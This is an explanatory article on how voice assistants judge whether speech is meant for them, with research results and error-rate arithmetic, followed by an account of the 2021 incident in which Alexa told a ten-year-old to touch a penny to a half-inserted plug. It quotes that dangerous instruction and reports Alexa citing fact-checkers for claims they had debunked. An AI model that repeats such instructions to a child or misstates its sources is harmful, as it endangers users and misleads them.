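Amazon has also worked on detecting whether a sound comes from a loudspeaker, which would not require a known recording. VentureBeat describes a system that uses the sound's frequencies and the tiny differences in when it reaches each of the Echo's microphones. The timing helps to distinguish a television, which stays in one place, from a person walking around, but it isn't enough on its own because people also sit still. Trained on 311 hours of recordings, the system improved the recognition of media sound by between 8% and 37%, depending on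 the type.

Fingerprinting does not screen out conversation in the room. When a dinner guest quotes the command "Alexa, turn off the lights", only her hosts' Echo picks it up. Amazon has no earlier recording of it and receives no copies from other homes, so the fingerprint matches nothing and the lights go off.

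## Judging whether speech is addressed to the device

To ignore the dinner guest's quoted command, a device has to judge from the sentence and what came before it that she is talking to her hosts. Engineers call this device-directed speech detection, which means classifying an utterance either as addressed to the assistant or as background speech or talk between people.

An assistant can use such a detector just after the wake word, to reject speech that woke the device by mistake, and after a first request, to let the user continue without repeating the wake word. Alexa's Follow-up Mode allows this second use. Amazon Science's *How Alexa knows when you're talking to her* gives the example of a customer who asks "Alexa, what's the weather?" and then just "How about tomorrow?" The Echo has to distinguish the second question from a child's shout or a voice on the television.

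### The cues

People speak differently to machines than to other people. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how 117 adults and children talked to an Amazon Echo and to a human experimenter. Both followed the same script, which included staged mishearings. Participants took longer to say their sentences and used a higher pitch with the Echo, and the children raised their pitch more than the adults did. The earlier studies it reviews often found louder and slower speech as well. Pitch is the less dependable cue, since in some of those studies English speakers used a higher pitch with a person than with a voice assistant.

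The researchers think people speak this way because they expect the device to misunderstand them. If so, the cue should weaken as speech recognition improves and people relax. It is also less reliable for advertisements, because actors speak slowly and clearly to everyone.

A device with at least two microphones can also estimate the direction of a sound. Speech from the direction of the television is more likely to be part of a broadcast, though somebody may be sitting next to the television.

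The wording also helps show whether speech is meant for the device. *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (Mallidi, Maas and colleagues, 2018) gives "play popular music" as an example of a request to Alexa and "well that's how we had all the training" as an example of other speech. Requests tend to be short and to reuse the same words, while conversation is less structured. The paper's examples of other speech also include "talk to alexa but we're talking to danny right now", which contains the assistant's name but isn't a request.

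The recogniser's confidence in its transcript is a less obvious cue. According to Amazon Science, Alexa's recogniser was trained on requests, so it assigns lower confidence to speech that does not resemble them. Low confidence therefore suggests that the speaker was talking to somebody else. But a running tap or an unfamiliar accent presumably lowers confidence too, so a detector that relies on this cue may ignore some owners more often than others.

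Finally, the preceding turn can help the device interpret a fragment. "And for tomorrow?" is a natural request after a question about the weather, but would be odd after a request for music. Some replies, such as "thank you", "stop" and "okay", remain ambiguous even with this context.

### Combining the cues into a score

Mallidi's team at Amazon combined three of these cues. One neural network processed the sound in slices of 25 milliseconds and summarised the utterance in two numbers. A second network processed the recogniser's transcript letter by letter and produced another two. The team added 18 measurements from the recogniser, including its confidence and the number of competing transcripts. A final network turned these 22 numbers into one score for how likely the person was to be talking to Alexa. As with the wake word, the device accepts any utterance that scores above a threshold.

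The researchers trained the system on 350,000 recorded utterances and tested it on 50,000 others. They report its equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the share of real requests it ignores (false rejections) equals the share of everything else it accepts (false acceptances). An equal error rate of 5% means that both shares are 5%.

| Cues | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 20.1% |
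| Sound | 10.9% |
| Recogniser's measurements | 9.3% |
| Sound and transcript | 8.6% |
| Transcript and recogniser's measurements | 6.9% |
| Sound and recogniser's measurements | 6.5% |
| All three | 5.2% |

The transcript was the weakest cue on its own, perhaps because the network that used it had less training data. Adding it to the other two cues still cut the error rate by a fifth, so the words contained information that the other cues lacked.

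According to *Streaming ResLSTM with Causal Mean Aggregation for Device-Directed Utterance Detection* (2020), the recogniser's measurements take more computing than the sound does, and some may not be available until the person has finished speaking. Amazon therefore kept working on detectors that use only sound. For follow-up questions, it also tried a model that uses the current turn, the previous turn and the recogniser's confidence. Amazon Science reports an equal error rate of 9.1% for this model, compared with 10.6% for the best detector based on sound alone and 19.2% for a version of the model that ignored word order.

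By 2024, researchers were building detectors on large language models, which had already learned much about how people phrase things. *A Multimodal Approach to Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one. Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) describe another, built at Apple, in *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*. They recorded 1,300 people solving tasks such as crossword puzzles together and sometimes asking an assistant for help, which produced a natural mixture of requests and talk between people.

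Their language model received the transcript of the first request and up to eight possible transcripts of what came next. After "play music", for example, the alternatives might be "turn it up a bit", "turn it up a bet" and "term it up a pit". Without special training, the model did badly. When it saw only the second utterance, it accepted 46.7% of the speech that was not for the assistant, and adding the first request raised this to 74.7%. (The researchers counted any rambling answer from the model as an acceptance, which accounts for part of this.)

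After training, including the first request helped the detector instead of hurting it. With a classifier on top of the language model, including the request lowered the equal error rate from 9.5% to 7.9%. At a threshold that rejected 10% of real follow-ups, it reduced the share of other speech that the detector accepted from 8.3% to 4.8%. The team listened to some of the utterances that only the version without the first request had accepted and found that they didn't continue that request.

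### One large model and one small one

Apple's *SELMA* (Wagner, Churchill and colleagues, 2025) replaces several specialised programs with one model of about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The model detects the wake phrase, transcribes speech and judges whether the person is addressing the assistant. The researchers ask it in plain English what the person says and whether the query is "directed towards a virtual assistant". It writes the transcript first, then answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" is used as the score for whether the speech is addressed to the assistant.

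On about 36,000 test queries, SELMA had an equal error rate of 7.78% for judging whether speech was addressed to the device, compared with 10.00% for the best earlier system. Before the extra training, the general-purpose audio model it was built on had an error rate of 51.7%, about chance level. This result and Rudovic's suggest that a fluent language model cannot automatically detect when someone is talking to it.

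SELMA's equal error rate for detecting the wake phrase was only 0.12%. The two tests used different recordings, so the comparison is rough, but detecting a fixed phrase is clearly far easier than telling whom the speaker is addressing.

A model the size of SELMA won't fit on a small speaker. In *Adaptive Knowledge Distillation for Device-Directed Speech Detection*, Chi, Pesce and colleagues (2025) used distillation to train a network of about 5 million parameters to imitate a speech recogniser with 79 million. They tested it on Apple's own recordings, with "Agent" in place of the real wake word.

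| How the request starts | Equal error rate without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Agent" | 1.57% | 1.05% |
| "Agent" | 5.24% | 4.19% |
| No wake word (follow-up) | 10.87% | 8.70% |

Distillation helped in all three cases, but the wake phrase mattered more. Without a wake phrase, even the improved detector had about eight times the error rate it had with "Hey Agent". The gap between "Agent" and "Hey Agent" supports the advice of Schönherr's team to use a two-word wake phrase.

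### What a 5% error rate means at home

An equal error rate does not reflect how much of the speech in a room is meant for the assistant. Suppose a device without a wake word picks up 1,000 utterances in a day, of which 50 are requests. At an equal error rate of 5%, it accepts 95% of the requests, or 47.5 on average. It also accepts 5% of the other 950 utterances, also 47.5, so half of what it acts on is television or talk between people.

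If p is the share of utterances that are requests and e is the equal error rate, the share of accepted utterances that are real requests is

p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e].

This is one half whenever p equals e, as it does here. In the test by Mallidi and colleagues, p was much higher, because 38,000 of the 50,000 utterances were requests. With an equal error rate of 5.2%, their detector would accept about 36,000 requests and 620 other utterances, so fewer than 2% of its acceptances would be mistakes. A device that checks speech only after its wake word probably receives a mixture closer to that one. For a smart speaker that listens to everything, Kim and colleagues, who developed the Selective Attention System, assume that about 8% of speech segments are requests. With an equal error rate of 5%, 38% of the segments that speaker accepted would not be requests.

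Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the home with 1,000 utterances, the best detector from Rudovic and colleagues would accept 45 requests and about 46 utterances not meant for the device if it were set to miss 10% of requests. If it were set to miss only 5%, the unwanted acceptances would rise to about 159. The detector would have to accept no more than about 0.5% of other speech to keep the 45 requests and have only one in ten acceptances be unwanted.

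This is a good reason for manufacturers to keep the wake word. The wake word filters out nearly all other speech before the second detector runs. A follow-up mode reduces that protection, but only briefly after a request, when another is more likely than usual.

### "Turn that on"

Some sentences are impossible to classify from their sound and words alone. A woman in her living room who says "Turn that on" might be asking either her husband or the assistant to switch on a lamp, and she could say it in exactly the same way to both. Kim and colleagues give this example along with "do it again" and "what did you say".

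The preceding conversation may show whom a speaker is addressing. If a woman has just asked the assistant whether the lamp is off, she is probably still talking to the assistant, but if she has spent the last minute discussing the lamp with her husband, she is probably talking to him.

The Selective Attention System uses this kind of history in the last of three stages. The first stage uses the microphones to locate the main voice and suppress sound from other directions. The second scores each utterance on features such as pitch and pace and, if the device has a camera, on where people are looking. The third uses the scores, pauses and speech from the previous eight seconds, and lowers the new score if people seem to be talking to one another. It doesn't use the words, because the system decides before any transcription. In the lamp example, it would register only that a likely request had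 come just before.

Kim and colleagues measure the result with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of accepted utterances that were really for the device, and recall R is the share of utterances for the device that it accepted. Their F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is high only if both are high. The detector in the 1,000-utterance example has a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.5, so its F1 is 0.66. F1 depends on the share of requests in the test, unlike an equal error rate, so a reader can't rank the Selective Attention System against SELMA by these figures.

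| Version of the system | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Sound and camera | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Sound and camera, without the history stage | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The team tested the system on 60 hours of its own private recordings, in which one person spoke to the device while up to three others chatted. The team deliberately included many ambiguous sentences, so history should matter more in these recordings than in an ordinary home. Nobody outside the company has checked the results, and the team describes them in the paper as indicative rather than established.

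The precision of 0.89 is an average over recording sessions. Across all sessions combined, the sound-only version accepted 83% of speech to the device and 3.8% of speech between people. Since about 12% of the speech was for the device, this implies a precision of roughly 0.75.

The F1 of 0.57 without the history stage is harder to accept. According to the paper, that stage multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1, so it can lower a score but never raise it. Every utterance that passed the threshold with the stage should therefore still pass without it, and recall should be at least 0.93, but the paper reports 0.55. The F1 is also slightly too high, since it can't exceed the average of precision and recall, which are both 0.55. Either the description omits something or the comparison changed more than the one stage. The Apple experiment with follow-up questions is better evidence that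 history helps, and it found a smaller benefit.

Conversation history can also mislead the assistant. If a user gives it a command and then turns to a friend and says "do it again", the earlier command makes the remark look like another one. When a television was playing, the share of speech not meant for it that the Selective Attention System accepted rose from 2.1% to 7.8%, which would mean about 74 unwanted acceptances in the home with 1,000 utterances. A stricter threshold reduced the rate to 3.4% but lowered recall by six percentage points. The television speech most often accepted was characters asking each other direct questions.

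### Whose voice it is

Speaker recognition compares a voice with samples from known speakers to establish who is talking. It does not show whether they are talking to the device, which is what device-directed speech detection judges. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists speaker recognition among the ways to filter out bystanders and television. A dialogue system can compute a code that characterises a voice and ignore voices with a different code. Alternatively, a language model can judge whether the words are relevant to the conversation.

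Voice profiles on home assistants do not stop a stranger from waking the device, and Amazon's optional voice check covers only some purchases.

The two methods fail on different speech, as a few cases from earlier show.

| What the device picks up | Judging the addressee | Recognising the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Patton's remark, "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" | Should reject it, because he was talking to his colleague and his viewers | Rejects the order if only household voices can buy |
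| The Burger King actor's question about the Whopper | Accepts it, because he was talking to the device | Rejects it only if the device ignores all strangers |
| An owner who quotes "Alexa, turn off the lights" to a friend | Should reject it | Accepts it |
| A guest who asks the assistant for the weather | Accepts it | Rejects it if the device ignores all strangers |

A real detector might still get Patton's remark wrong, because the words after "Alexa" look much like a request. A device also sends the half-second of sound before the wake word, but that is too short to include "I love the little girl, saying". The detector would have to rely on Patton's relaxed tone or on the direction of the television.

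Almost every cue suggests that the Whopper question is a request, including the recogniser's confidence in such a clear sentence. A device might detect that the sound came from a television, but that would identify the source of the speech rather than whom it was for. Recognising the speaker would work much better.

A device that answers only voices it recognizes shuts out guests. Manufacturers could require a recognized voice for purchases and locks but let anyone ask about the weather. Under that rule, the device would still answer the question in Burger King's ad, because answering it only provides information.

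Recognising a speaker's voice also doesn't establish that the speaker has permission. If the Neitzels had set up a voice profile for Brooke, their Echo might have recognised her and still ordered the dollhouse. Her parents would also have needed a rule about what she could buy.

### Assistants that keep listening

Spoken chat modes make the judgement harder because the device keeps listening throughout the conversation. Some newer speech models are *full-duplex*, meaning they listen while they talk. The user can interrupt or add something without a wake word, but every other voice in the room also reaches the model.

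Most of the published evidence concerns these speech models rather than finished household products. Testing a speech model by itself can't measure how often Alexa+ or Google's Gemini for Home answers a bystander, because the microphones, the wake word and the follow-up settings would all affect that too.

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tested several such models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Live, by adding other speech while the model was talking. The model was supposed to keep answering if the user spoke to someone else or a voice came from the background. According to the benchmark scores listed in *HiThink Turn* (2026), Gemini Live did so in 99% of cases when the user spoke to another person, but in only 30% when there was background speech.

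Gemini's 99% success at ignoring side conversations may come partly from a general tendency to keep talking. When users in the same benchmark interrupted it because they wanted something, it responded only 33% of the time and continued its old answer 55% of the time. That tendency would not explain its poor score with background speech, however. The module that *HiThink Turn* proposes did better than Gemini with background speech, at 60%, but worse with side conversations, at 87%. Google has since released newer models, so the Gemini figures don't describe its current ones.

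*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests 14 models, including newer commercial ones such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 and xAI's Grok Voice. Its test of ignoring speech has two parts. The model must stay silent during the irrelevant speech, and that speech must not affect its later answer. If a user asks for a dinner recipe while a newsreader is talking about an egg shortage, a model that stays silent during the news but then suggests a recipe without eggs fails the second part. Across all the skills in the benchmark, the researchers found that the models were weak at this kind of follow-through.

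*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that more closely resembles conversation in a family living room. It contains 2,000 scenes, written with the help of a language model and read aloud by synthetic voices, each with three or four people and an assistant called Aria. In every scene, one person asks Aria for something and nobody else answers. The rest of the conversation includes remarks about Aria, requests to other people or devices, and people thinking aloud, none of which Aria should respond to. Each scene has two versions, one in which the request names Aria and one in which only the context shows whom the person is asking.

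The researchers tested eight models that anyone can download. These are the results for three of them when the request named Aria.

| Model | Spoke after the request | Correct, when it spoke | Stayed silent when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 95.5% | 45.3% | 92.7% |
| Voila | 80.5% | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| PersonaPlex | 99.0% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

PersonaPlex responded to almost every request because it hardly ever stopped talking. MiniCPM-o was much more selective, intruding on only 4% of requests to other people or devices. But silence was the right response about ten times per scene, so an overall failure rate of 7.3% produced roughly 1,490 intrusions across the 2,000 scenes, compared with 1,910 requests that got a response. Excluding a separate test of whether the models stopped talking, about 44% of the times MiniCPM-o spoke were mistakes. The base-rate problem thus appears even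 in clean synthetic speech, without television or kitchen noise.

That separate test covered a common family situation in which someone asks Aria a question and another person answers it while Aria is still talking. MiniCPM-o stopped within two seconds and stayed quiet in only 56% of these cases.

Naming Aria changed how often the eight models responded by at most 1.2 percentage points in either direction, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The models may have inferred from context that a request was for Aria, or they may have made little use of the name. The second explanation seems much more likely for a model like PersonaPlex.

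Ma and colleagues also gave the scenes to Gemini 3.1 Pro as written transcripts with the speakers' names, so it did not have to recognise any speech. It responded to 94.7% of the requests that named Aria but only 30.4% of those that relied on context instead. With a model this cautious, a family would soon learn to say "Aria" before every request, as they already do with a wake word.

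## The penny challenge: a real request with a dangerous answer

On 26 December 2021, Alexa told a ten-year-old girl to touch a coin to the live metal of a half-inserted plug. She had been talking to her family's Echo and wanted an answer, so even a perfect detector of device-directed speech would have accepted her request.

### The activity record

Bad weather had kept the girl and her mother, Kristin Livdahl, indoors. They had been doing physical challenges from a gym teacher's YouTube videos, such as lying down and rolling over while holding a shoe on one foot. According to the BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny*, the girl just wanted another challenge.

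*Penny Challenge* (Hamilton, 2021) transcribes a screenshot of the Alexa app's voice history that Livdahl posted on Twitter. The girl's request appears as "Tell me a challenge to do". Alexa replied that it had found something on the web, named ourcommunitynow.com as the source and continued, "The challenge is simple". It then told her to plug a phone charger about halfway into a wall outlet and "touch a penny to the exposed prongs".

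A coin across live prongs can cause a shock or start a fire. Livdahl was in the room and yelled "No, Alexa, no!" CTV News' *Alexa 'error' fixed after girl told to stick penny in socket* quotes her tweet, which says she yelled "like it was a dog". Her daughter said she was too smart to try it anyway.

The San Diego dollhouse story has no comparable record. Amazon also confirmed what Alexa had said, according to The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021). In its statement, Amazon called the answer an "error" and said it had taken "swift action to fix it", but did not explain the cause or the fix. Infopackets' *Alexa Tells Child to Play With Power Outlet* reports that Amazon apologised, although the statement it quotes contains no apology.

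### A warning to parents

The words came from a January 2020 news article. The entertainment site We Got This Covered gives the article's headline as "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" Infopackets lists the article among its sources and places the passage in the article's second paragraph, which explained what parents should look out for.

That month, people on TikTok were filming themselves doing the stunt. In Massachusetts, two teenagers scorched outlets at their high school and faced arson charges, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Alexa Told a 10-Year-Old Girl to Play*. Education Week (2020) published advice for schools to inform parents before something happened and for teachers to talk to children about the danger. TikTok later blocked a hashtag for the challenge, and many of the videos disappeared. The warnings stayed online, so by the end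 of 2021 a web search for the stunt presumably returned mostly pages warning against it.

A useful warning has to describe the danger, because parents can't watch for an "outlet challenge" if they don't know what it is. That description may use the same words as an instruction. Parents who read "The challenge is simple" under the warning headline learn how easily a child could get hurt, but the same sentence sounds like encouragement when a loudspeaker plays it to a child who has just asked for a challenge.

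### How a warning can become an instruction

Amazon published no technical account of the episode, so the following reconstruction relies on the activity record and on research papers from Amazon's Alexa group. The system that answered the girl may have differed from the ones in the papers.

Alexa searches the web when it has no answer of its own, as XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play* explains. The search probably used little more than the sentence in the log, which contains no sign that the speaker was ten or had been rolling around on the floor with a shoe on her foot.

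*In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale* (Zhang, Vu and Moschitti, 2022) describes the usual design for answering questions from the web. The system retrieves pages or passages related to the question, ranks this text, and splits it into candidate answers, such as single sentences. A selection model then chooses one candidate as the answer.

Suppose an article says that parents should know about a new craze, then describes the challenge, then warns that it can start a fire. Only the middle sentence looks like a reply to "Tell me a challenge to do", so a selector that is good at matching sentences to requests will pick it and drop the other two.

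The usual selector scores the middle sentence without using the other two. *Modeling Context in Answer Sentence Selection Systems on a Latency Budget* (Han, Soldaini and Moschitti, 2021) explains that such models score each sentence separately from the rest of its page, which makes them fast enough to search hundreds of documents while a user waits. The paper gives the example of a user asking how many digits are in pi. One page has the sentence "Currently, there are more than 22.4 trillion known digits", which never mentions pi, so a model that processes only that sentence can't identify what the digits belong to.

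Alexa then reads the chosen sentence aloud. On a screen, the headline would probably have appeared beside the passage or one click away. The Echo gave only the website's name, so a listener couldn't tell that the article was a warning. The app offered a link to the page, but the girl heard the answer through the speaker.

This design may also explain why Alexa chose this article. The choice puzzled XDA Developers because Alexa reportedly used Microsoft's Bing for web searches, and Bing ranked other articles and videos higher for the same words. If Alexa compared sentences from many pages, it could have chosen a lower-ranked page because one of its sentences fitted the request best. Another possible explanation is that Alexa searched a different index or received different results from Bing.

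### Would more context have helped?

Almost a year before the penny challenge, Han and colleagues at Amazon showed that models chose correct answers more often when they also read some of the surrounding text. On questions from a public collection, a model that read each sentence alone put a correct answer first 59.6% of the time. Adding the sentences just before and after raised this to 65.3%, and a larger model that also used related sentences from elsewhere on the page reached 66.8%. The extra time was at most about two millionths of a second per candidate.

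It might not have stopped this answer, though. These models learn to judge whether a sentence answers the question. In the pi example, the neighbouring sentences help by showing that the digits belong to pi. The sentences around the penny passage would have shown that it described a challenge, which could have raised its score. To reject the passage, a model would have to learn to judge whether the page recommends what it describes.

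The training data did not obviously teach that either. Annotators for the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built marked whether a candidate answered the question correctly and sufficiently, and a good answer also had to be direct and conversational. The penny sentence is very direct. These criteria suit factual questions, for which a bad answer is usually just wrong. A request for a challenge has no correct answer, and a description of a dangerous challenge can be accurate.

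### Other pages read the wrong way round

Google had a similar problem two months earlier. The Verge reports that a search for "had a seizure now what" displayed advice from a web page's list of what *not* to do during a seizure. That answer appeared as text on a search page, so the fault doesn't depend on speech.

Alexa was still making this kind of mistake in 2024. *Amazon’s Alexa has been giving more incorrect answers attributed to fact checkers* (2024), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, describes tests in which Alexa presented false claims as facts and credited them to organisations that had debunked them. In its first report, Full Fact found that Alexa cited it for the claim that a facility in Alaska had generated recent Northern Lights, a claim its article had rejected. Later that month Alexa cited the Australian Associated Press for a claim that American regulators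 had found no evidence that the mpox virus exists.

Amazon told Full Fact that its automated systems look for "the most relevant information" and had pulled these responses "out of context" from their sources, including websites that post inaccurate claims to debunk them. This is the closest Amazon has come to explaining the penny answer, although it made the statement almost three years later, about other answers. A fact-checker mentions a claim to reject it, much as Jim Patton mentioned an order as part of a joke, and in both cases the listener needs the surrounding words to recognize the speaker's purpose.

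Many of Full Fact's test questions produced no error. Alexa sometimes said it could not help, and sometimes it cited a fact check accurately. Amazon said Alexa had given the incorrect responses "a very small number of times". The tests show that the fault had persisted or returned, but not how common it was.

### Was Alexa too literal?

Alexa's error was in selecting the answer. The request in the activity record matches Livdahl's account, which rules out a mishearing, and Alexa did not pick up somebody else's conversation.

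Alexa arguably took the request too literally. A gym teacher hearing the same sentence would know that the girl wanted something fun and safe to do at home. Alexa appears to have searched for text that matched her words. On the web, "challenge" often means a viral stunt, and the reply was a challenge she could have done, so it fitted the literal request. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, made a broader version of this argument to CNBC at the time. We Got This Covered quotes him as saying that no AI was "remotely close to understanding the everyday physical or psychological world".

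Google Assistant's answers to the same request make this explanation less convincing. When Gizmodo's writer asked it for a challenge, it offered thought exercises that seemed to be prewritten, such as choosing a film to enter as a character, with no way back. These answers were safe because of their source, and the assistant could have given them without understanding much, by matching the word "challenge" to a list of harmless answers. They also didn't come much closer to what Livdahl's daughter wanted, which was another physical game.

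A better grasp of the request might have made the penny challenge look more suitable. Suppose Alexa had worked out that a child wanted a short physical challenge using things found at home. The stunt fits that description well, and according to the headline, kids were doing it. To reject it, Alexa would have needed to know that the stunt was dangerous or that the article was against it.

The lack of an adequate check on Alexa's source or on the safety of its answer explains the failure better than a misunderstanding of the request does. Literal matching mattered mainly because it sent a child's request to the open web. Alexa did misunderstand the child in the everyday sense, since a child who asks for a game also wants not to be electrocuted, but saying so doesn't much help an engineer decide which part of the system should have stopped the answer.

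A source check and a safety filter would also catch different mistakes. If a website sincerely recommended the penny stunt, the source check would pass the answer because the page endorses it, but a filter for physical danger should stop it. The false claim about the Northern Lights poses no physical danger, so only the source check would catch it.

A safety filter has its own trade-off between false acceptance and false rejection. A worried parent who asks what the penny challenge is needs an answer that describes it, but a filter that blocks every mention of coins and outlets would block warnings about the challenge as well as the dare itself. The system has to evaluate the request and the answer together, and it helps to know whether a child is asking.

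### One answer at a time

On 28 December, two days after Livdahl's post, The Verge asked Alexa for a challenge and could not get a similar result. Even when its reporter asked for a challenge from the web, Alexa either did not respond or drew on a very limited pool. XDA Developers got a generic error message.

These results suggest that Amazon restricted web answers to this kind of request. If it had only removed the one article, Alexa could have used the next page about a viral stunt. The restriction was a sensible emergency measure, but we can infer little from it about what Alexa would have done if a child had asked for a dare or a trick to try on a brother. Amazon told Business Insider that it was "taking steps to help prevent something similar from happening again", but did not say what those steps were.

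Full Fact's experience in 2024 shows the weakness of correcting individual answers. After its first report, the questions it had flagged no longer produced the errors. When it tried different questions later that month, Alexa made the same kind of mistake with other fact-checkers' articles. Amazon corrected most of those too, but several days later Alexa was still giving a wrong answer about the American health official Anthony Fauci, taken from an entertainment news site that had also rejected the claim.

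### Safeguards for children

When Livdahl's daughter asked her question, Alexa already had an optional mode for children. Livdahl later said she would turn it on, which suggests it was off that day. Amazon says parents can set up profiles for up to four children under 13 per household and use a dashboard to control what Alexa does for them. As with the purchase code in 2017, parents have to set this up themselves. XDA Developers warned that the children's mode contained plenty of third-party material that Amazon might not check, so it is uncertain whether the mode would have blocked the penny answer.

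*Amazon Rolls Out Generative AI 'Explore with Alexa' Experience for Curious Kids* (2023) describes a different approach that Amazon took in October 2023. Explore with Alexa, a feature for subscribers to its paid children's service, lets children chat about subjects such as animals, nature and science. Amazon said it would adapt material from trusted sources, use generative AI to produce tens of thousands of possible responses and have specialist children's writers help review them before Alexa could use them. This should work well against the penny problem, because a reviewer would presumably delete "touch a penny to the exposed prongs".

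But prepared answers cover only part of what children ask. Amazon said children were asking Alexa more than 25 million questions a month. If the assistant answered all of them from the open web and one answer in a million were dangerous, children would hear about 25 dangerous answers a month. Testers trying a few thousand questions would probably see none. Tens of thousands of reviewed responses can cover the popular questions, but an assistant still needs a rule for the rest, even if the rule is to reply "I don't know."

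*Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids* (Magid, 2025) reports that by November 2025 Amazon had added generative AI to Alexa more widely and launched new AI-powered devices for children. A language model can read the rest of an article and compose an answer instead of copying one sentence, which makes this mistake easier to avoid. But a child may then hear an answer that nobody has read, unless Amazon prepares those answers in advance too.

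Livdahl's shout became the title of a 2024 paper, "No, Alexa, no!", by Kurian, who proposes ways to make AI safer for children. Kurian warns of an "empathy gap" in the language models behind chatbots, which can respond fluently to a child without grasping what the child needs. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often this happens. The penny answer is also an imperfect example of the gap, since Alexa seems to have read out a journalist's sentence rather than composed one. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’*, Kurian wants companies to follow clear principles based on research into child development, because developers competing commercially may otherwise lack the support they need to protect their youngest users. This recommendation applies both to systems that read out existing text and to those that compose their own.

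Nobody appears to have published a test from 2025 or 2026 of how household assistants answer children who ask for dares or challenges. Such a test would need many wordings, children's and adults' voices, and devices with and without a child profile. It would also need to count how often the assistant refuses harmless requests, because otherwise an assistant that answered every request for a challenge with an error message, as Alexa did for XDA Developers after the fix, would get a perfect score.
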